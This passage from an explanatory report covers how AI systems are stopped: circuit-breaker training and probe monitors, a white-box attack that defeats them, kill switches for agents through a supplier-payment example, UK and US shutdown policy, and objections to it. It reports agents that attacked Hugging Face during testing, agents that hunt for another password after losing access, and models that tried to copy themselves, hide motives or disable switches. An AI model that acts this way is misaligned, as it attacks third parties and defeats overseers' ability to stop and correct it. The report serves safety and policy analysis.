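| Circuit breakers | 6.2% | 3.1% | 3.4% | 11.2% |

Monitoring alone, without any change to the model, provided most of the protection. The comparison may overstate how well the probes work, because the attackers didn't know about them and so didn't try to defeat them. The table also shows that Llama refused nearly three times as many ordinary requests with circuit breakers as without them, a drawback that the ability tests didn't detect. Anthropic's classifiers refuse far fewer ordinary requests, but they cover only a few kinds of weapon, while the circuit breakers covered many kinds of harm.

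The strongest results did not hold up when Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, re-tested the models a month later with direct access to their internals. Zou and colleagues had reported attack success rates of 9.6% for Llama and 15.7% for Mistral in such a setting, and Schwinn reached 100%. Schwinn cautions that the finding may not carry over to ordinary users of a hosted model, who don't have that access. But it matters for models whose weights are public. Circuit breakers have the most to offer for those models, because a developer can't make people run a separate classifier alongside a model they have downloaded.

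### Does a changed representation mean a changed belief?

A language model doesn't store each belief as a single number the way the delivery robot did, so researchers have to infer its beliefs from other evidence. They can check whether its answers stay consistent when people ask in different ways, or whether a probe can recover the information from its activations. The two kinds of evidence can disagree. A probe that detects harmful replies shows that the activations contain something correlated with harm, but that might be only the vocabulary of weapons chemistry. To call it a belief in the robot's sense, researchers would also have to show that it affects what the model writes.

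Circuit breakers change the activations. When Zou and colleagues gave the retrained Llama the opening of a harmful reply, its activations diverged sharply from the original model's from the tenth layer on, before it had generated any text. However, activations can change this much without losing information. For example, turning (3, 4) through 90 degrees gives (4, −3), and the cosine between the two is 0. If training turned every harmful activation the same way, the cosine between the old and new activations would also be 0, but all the information would still be there for a new probe to find.

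Schwinn's result suggests that much of the knowledge survives. If an attack can make the retrained model give a harmful answer, the knowledge behind that answer must still be in its weights, even if it is hard to reach in normal use. On that reading, the training blocked an action and left the belief largely unchanged. The ability tests are also consistent with this, but they cover general knowledge and include little about the topics the training targeted.

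A more direct test would be to ask the retrained model harmless questions that rely on the same facts, such as whether two cleaning products give off a poisonous gas when mixed. If it still gives the right warning, it has lost only the ability to write the instructions. If it now answers that the mixture is safe, the training has changed what it tells people about the world, and someone who relies on that answer could get hurt.

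## Kill switches for deployed AI services

A kill switch is meant to shut down an entire AI system. Cutting off one reply doesn't stop an agent that has already sent instructions to other companies' systems. An AI service usually runs as many processes on many servers and acts through accounts that other firms control, so whoever presses the switch has to reach every process and account.

### One agent and four payments

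Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent runs as several processes on rented servers, and a language model hosted by another firm chooses each step. When the agent approves a payment, a separate program queues it and later sends it to the bank, using a digital key that identifies the agent. The agent has also delegated haulage bills to a logistics firm's agent, which has its own key.

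At 2 p.m. an accountant discovers that the agent has been accepting forged invoices. Four payments to the fraudster are at different stages.

| Payment | Where it is at 2 p.m. | Does ending the agent's processes stop it? | Does revoking the agent's key stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| £4,000 | In the fraudster's account | No | No |
| £6,000 | At the bank, which will send it at 4 p.m. | No | No |
| £5,000 | In the company's queue | No | Yes |
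| £3,000 | With the logistics firm's agent, which will pay at 3 p.m. | No | No |

Ending the agent's processes doesn't cancel payment instructions it has already passed to other programs. Cloud software may also restart the processes, as it often does when a program stops unexpectedly. The company also has to pause the queue and any scheduled tasks that would start new work.

Revoking the agent's key makes the bank refuse the £5,000 payment, wherever the agent is running, because the bank enforces the block. But the bank has already accepted the £6,000 payment and may not check the key again before sending it, so someone has to cancel that payment separately. If the agent's key is the company's only access to the bank's system, revoking it first would prevent the company from cancelling the payment, so an employee needs a separate login.

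To stop the £3,000 payment, the company has to revoke the second agent's key or reach someone at the logistics firm within an hour. It can do this only if it has a list of the tasks and keys its agent has handed out. No switch can retrieve the £4,000. The company can ask the bank to try to recover it, but that is a new transaction and may fail.

Cutting the agent's network connection would also leave the £6,000 and £3,000 payments in place. If the agent never received the bank's confirmation of a payment, it might pay the same invoice again after a restart, just as the interrupted database import could duplicate rows.

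Perez distinguishes hard stops, which revoke an agent's identity and authorisations, from soft stops, which remove its permissions or its access to tools. A third option is to enforce the stop in the computing hardware. All three limit what the agent can do next, but the company still has to deal separately with what the agent has already set in motion.

### The UK's advice on pulling the plug

On 20 August 2026, the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published advice for organisations that build or operate AI agents, after several incidents in which AI models did things nobody had authorised. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* describes the advice as interim, with formal guidance to follow.

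According to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*, the centre recommends an emergency shutdown that lets an organisation quickly "pull the plug" on an agent that behaves unexpectedly. It also recommends logging what agents do and making each action traceable to a particular system or user. In the payment example, if the agent and the accountant shared one bank login, the bank's records couldn't show which of them had ordered the £6,000 payment. Revoking the login to stop the agent would also lock out the accountant.

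In earlier guidance, summarised in CyberMaterial's *NCSC releases agentic AI security*, the NCSC tells organisations to decide before deployment who has the authority to shut an agent down. It also recommends temporary credentials that the organisation can revoke once a task is complete. If the credentials also expire by themselves, they are fail-safe, like a stop circuit that needs a steady current. A key that lasts ten minutes stops working even if nobody notices a problem, unless the system that issues keys renews it automatically.

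### Who stopped the July 2026 attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's security team and software agents detected the intrusion and stopped it without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents four days later.

Hugging Face could protect its own servers, but it could not switch off agents running at another company. OpenAI could switch them off, but it first had to find out that they were its own. If the agents had moved on to another target in the meantime, Hugging Face's defences would not have protected that target.

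The agents' own messages and reasoning helped investigators work out what had happened. The first public account described a single system that had strayed while pursuing its test objective. Perez notes that reports published on 26 August replaced that account. In one of them, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that 700 had joined the attack. The investigators could not have established this from Hugging Face's records of the intrusion alone. If OpenAI had responded by deleting the agents and everything they had written, the mistaken first account might not have been corrected.

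### Saving the agent's state before restarting it

Ending a process erases any records held only in its memory, so it helps to copy them first. But if the payment agent were sending £500 every ten seconds, another £15,000 would go out during five minutes of copying. The company can avoid both losses by revoking the key immediately, then freezing the processes, which halts them without clearing their memory. It can then copy the records before ending the processes.

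Operators should freeze the agent soon after revoking its access to the bank, because an agent that is still running will get an error the next time it tries to pay. It still believes that the invoices are real, and language-model agents have been known to search for another password after such an error.

The most useful record for investigators is the agent's context, which includes the forged invoices and the tool calls that followed. The model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) don't normally change while it is in use. Saving the weights lets investigators run the same model again, but they need the context to reproduce what this agent did. They also need the contents of the queue, the list of delegated tasks and the bank's record of what it received.

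Restarting from the saved context without correction would be dangerous. The agent would still treat the fraudster as a supplier and might approve the next forged invoice. It might also record the £5,000 payment as made because it had put that payment in the queue. The company has to tell the agent that the invoices were forged and which payments went through, and check its list of unpaid invoices against the bank's records.

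### What the laws and bills require

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk system, such as one used in hiring, with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it "in a safe state". The Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The article doesn't cover preserving records or restarting the system. Another provision requires organisations using such a system to suspend it if they have reason to think it poses a serious enough risk. Perez criticises the Act for not specifying who may order a suspension, on what evidence, or when the system may resume.

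"Safe state" is also hard to interpret for software that acts through other firms. The payment agent probably isn't a high-risk system under the Act. If it were, its operator could argue that ending its processes brought it to a halt, even though the bank would still send the £6,000 two hours later.

California's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have required developers, before training certain powerful models, to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown." The legislature passed the bill in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

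Newsom returned to the idea on 18 September 2026 with an executive order telling state officials and outside experts to recommend changes to the law by 16 November. The order does not itself require a kill switch, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* reports that the officials and experts had to consider whether a compulsory switch was technically feasible, and whether independent checks could keep confirming that it worked.

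*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes recommendations that would require companies to develop verified plans for containing and shutting down their models, and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The recommendations are not yet law. According to *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, an analysis on the governance blog Bureau of AI, the governor-elect intends to work on them with the legislature from January.

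### Two bills in Congress

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them and offer them to outside users. Those companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off some or all of its users, and shut it down completely.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order such steps after determining that a serious incident had occurred. Serious incidents would include sabotage of a shutdown instruction and unintended behaviour that killed at least ten people or caused $100 million in damage. The company would then have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (its operating records), notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order, which officials would check.

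The bill directs the Secretary to consider requiring less drastic measures, such as slowing a model down or moving the services that depend on it to a backup. It doesn't define a safe state or set conditions for switching a model back on.

The bill would not cover most of the payment agent's problems. The company that pays its suppliers doesn't earn $500 million a year from the model, so the duties would fall on the model's developer. The developer could stop the model from choosing further steps, but the queue would still send the £5,000 and the bank would still send the £6,000. The duty to preserve telemetry might not cover the company's queue or its list of delegated tasks.

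The bill also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The July attack grew out of a test but hit a real company. The bill's definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment, which suggests that an attack on outsiders would not be exempt. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so a company facing an order could dispute its meaning. The draft is dated 13 July, before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so the exemption could not have been a response to that disclosure.

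The US House of Representatives received the bill as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. On 16 September, Senator John Kennedy sought unanimous consent to fast-track another bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, but Senator Rand Paul objected. His objection blocked the fast track but did not defeat the bill. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports Kennedy as saying that anyone selling an advanced model in the United States would have to give it a kill switch, and that the developer would decide when to use it. Kennedy's summary doesn't specify what state the system should stop in, what to preserve or when it may restart.

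Perez wrote in October that Congress had not enacted a federal regime for stopping AI systems. Both bills will lapse unless they become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. In November, three House members outlined another proposal, the SAFE AI Act. According to Bureau of AI, it includes emergency powers to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

### How often anyone stops a harmful system

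Perez looked for evidence of stops in about 1,400 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm. Two language models from different laboratories coded each incident independently, following a protocol Perez had fixed in advance. Perez kept 1,213 incidents for analysis and found no stop in roughly 80% of them.

Perez examined what was missing in incidents where someone could have stopped the system but didn't. In cases of deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, somebody usually had a practical way to intervene, but nobody had clear legal authority to use it. The technical means of stopping the system was more often missing in incidents involving vehicles, robots and AI agents. Systems with more autonomy were still more likely to be stopped overall, which is compatible with this finding because the analysis of what was missing covers only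 the incidents without a stop.

The 80% figure covers only cases in the database, which collects cases of harm, so it doesn't measure how often people manage to stop AI systems in general. A system that someone stopped in time may never appear there. A report may also describe the harm but not how it ended, so the coding could miss a stop. Using two models helps catch one model's random mistakes, but models trained on similar text may misread a report in the same way. It is even harder to code whether somebody could have stopped a system, because that requires a judgement about something that didn't happen.

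Perez also surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation could resume. Korea, for example, provides for an emergency shutdown only when a government agency requests one. None of the leading AI developers' own safety frameworks provided for halting a model that was already running.

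These surveys support the case for better rules, but they don't show that a binding duty would have prevented much of the harm. Showing this would require comparing similar systems with and without such a duty, and few places have binding rules.

### Objections to a kill switch

Paul's main objection was that AI will be built into services throughout the economy. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. If a hospital relies on a model to check for dangerous drug combinations, switching the model off could endanger patients who have nothing to do with the emergency that prompted the shutdown.

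The House bill partly addresses this problem with graduated measures, provision for backups, and a requirement that the Secretary consider the risk to critical infrastructure. An earlier version of the model could keep the hospital's service running if only the new version is faulty. But it may handle the hospital's instructions differently, so the hospital would have to test it before an emergency. Bureau of AI argues that a shutdown order is only "a paper control" if nobody has mapped its effects on dependent systems.

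Another worry is that a government could use the switch to punish a company or silence a service. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* notes that the bill would give officials no direct access to a developer's servers, so the company would carry out each order itself. Each order would also have to be proportionate to the incident.

These safeguards are weaker than they sound. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile, and the request would fail if the Secretary didn't answer within five days. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. If it disobeyed the order while it waited, it could be fined up to $20 million a day. In 25 days the fines could reach $500 million, the annual revenue at which the bill begins to apply.

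A government can already force a shutdown without a dedicated law. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The government cited a method of bypassing the models' safeguards, while Anthropic argued that the method was narrow and already known. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July, after training a classifier to block the bypass.

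Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts. A kill-switch law could provide that process, so rejecting such a law doesn't remove the danger of misuse. The episode also shows that a stop can affect more than its target when the company lacks a precise enough control. The House bill would at least require companies to be able to suspend particular accounts.

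A switch may also fail to reach every copy of a model. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* warns that a capable model might copy itself across the internet, hide its motives or disable the switch, and reports that models have already been caught trying all three. Even if a model does none of these things, its developer can't switch off copies that other people have downloaded.

Revoking credentials still helps when a copy of the payment agent is running on an unknown server, because the copy can't use a key that the bank no longer accepts. Perez also proposes an emergency power over computing infrastructure, which could let authorities cut off a copy without the developer's help. But officials would have to find the copy first, and it might be running in another country or on somebody's own hardware.

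Perez therefore wants the law to provide for stops that fail, with backup channels and measures to contain and repair the damage. For the payment agent, the bank could set a daily limit of £10,000. The limit would cap each day's losses even if the accountant noticed the fraud too late and the kill switch didn't work, though it would also delay payments to honest suppliers on busy days.
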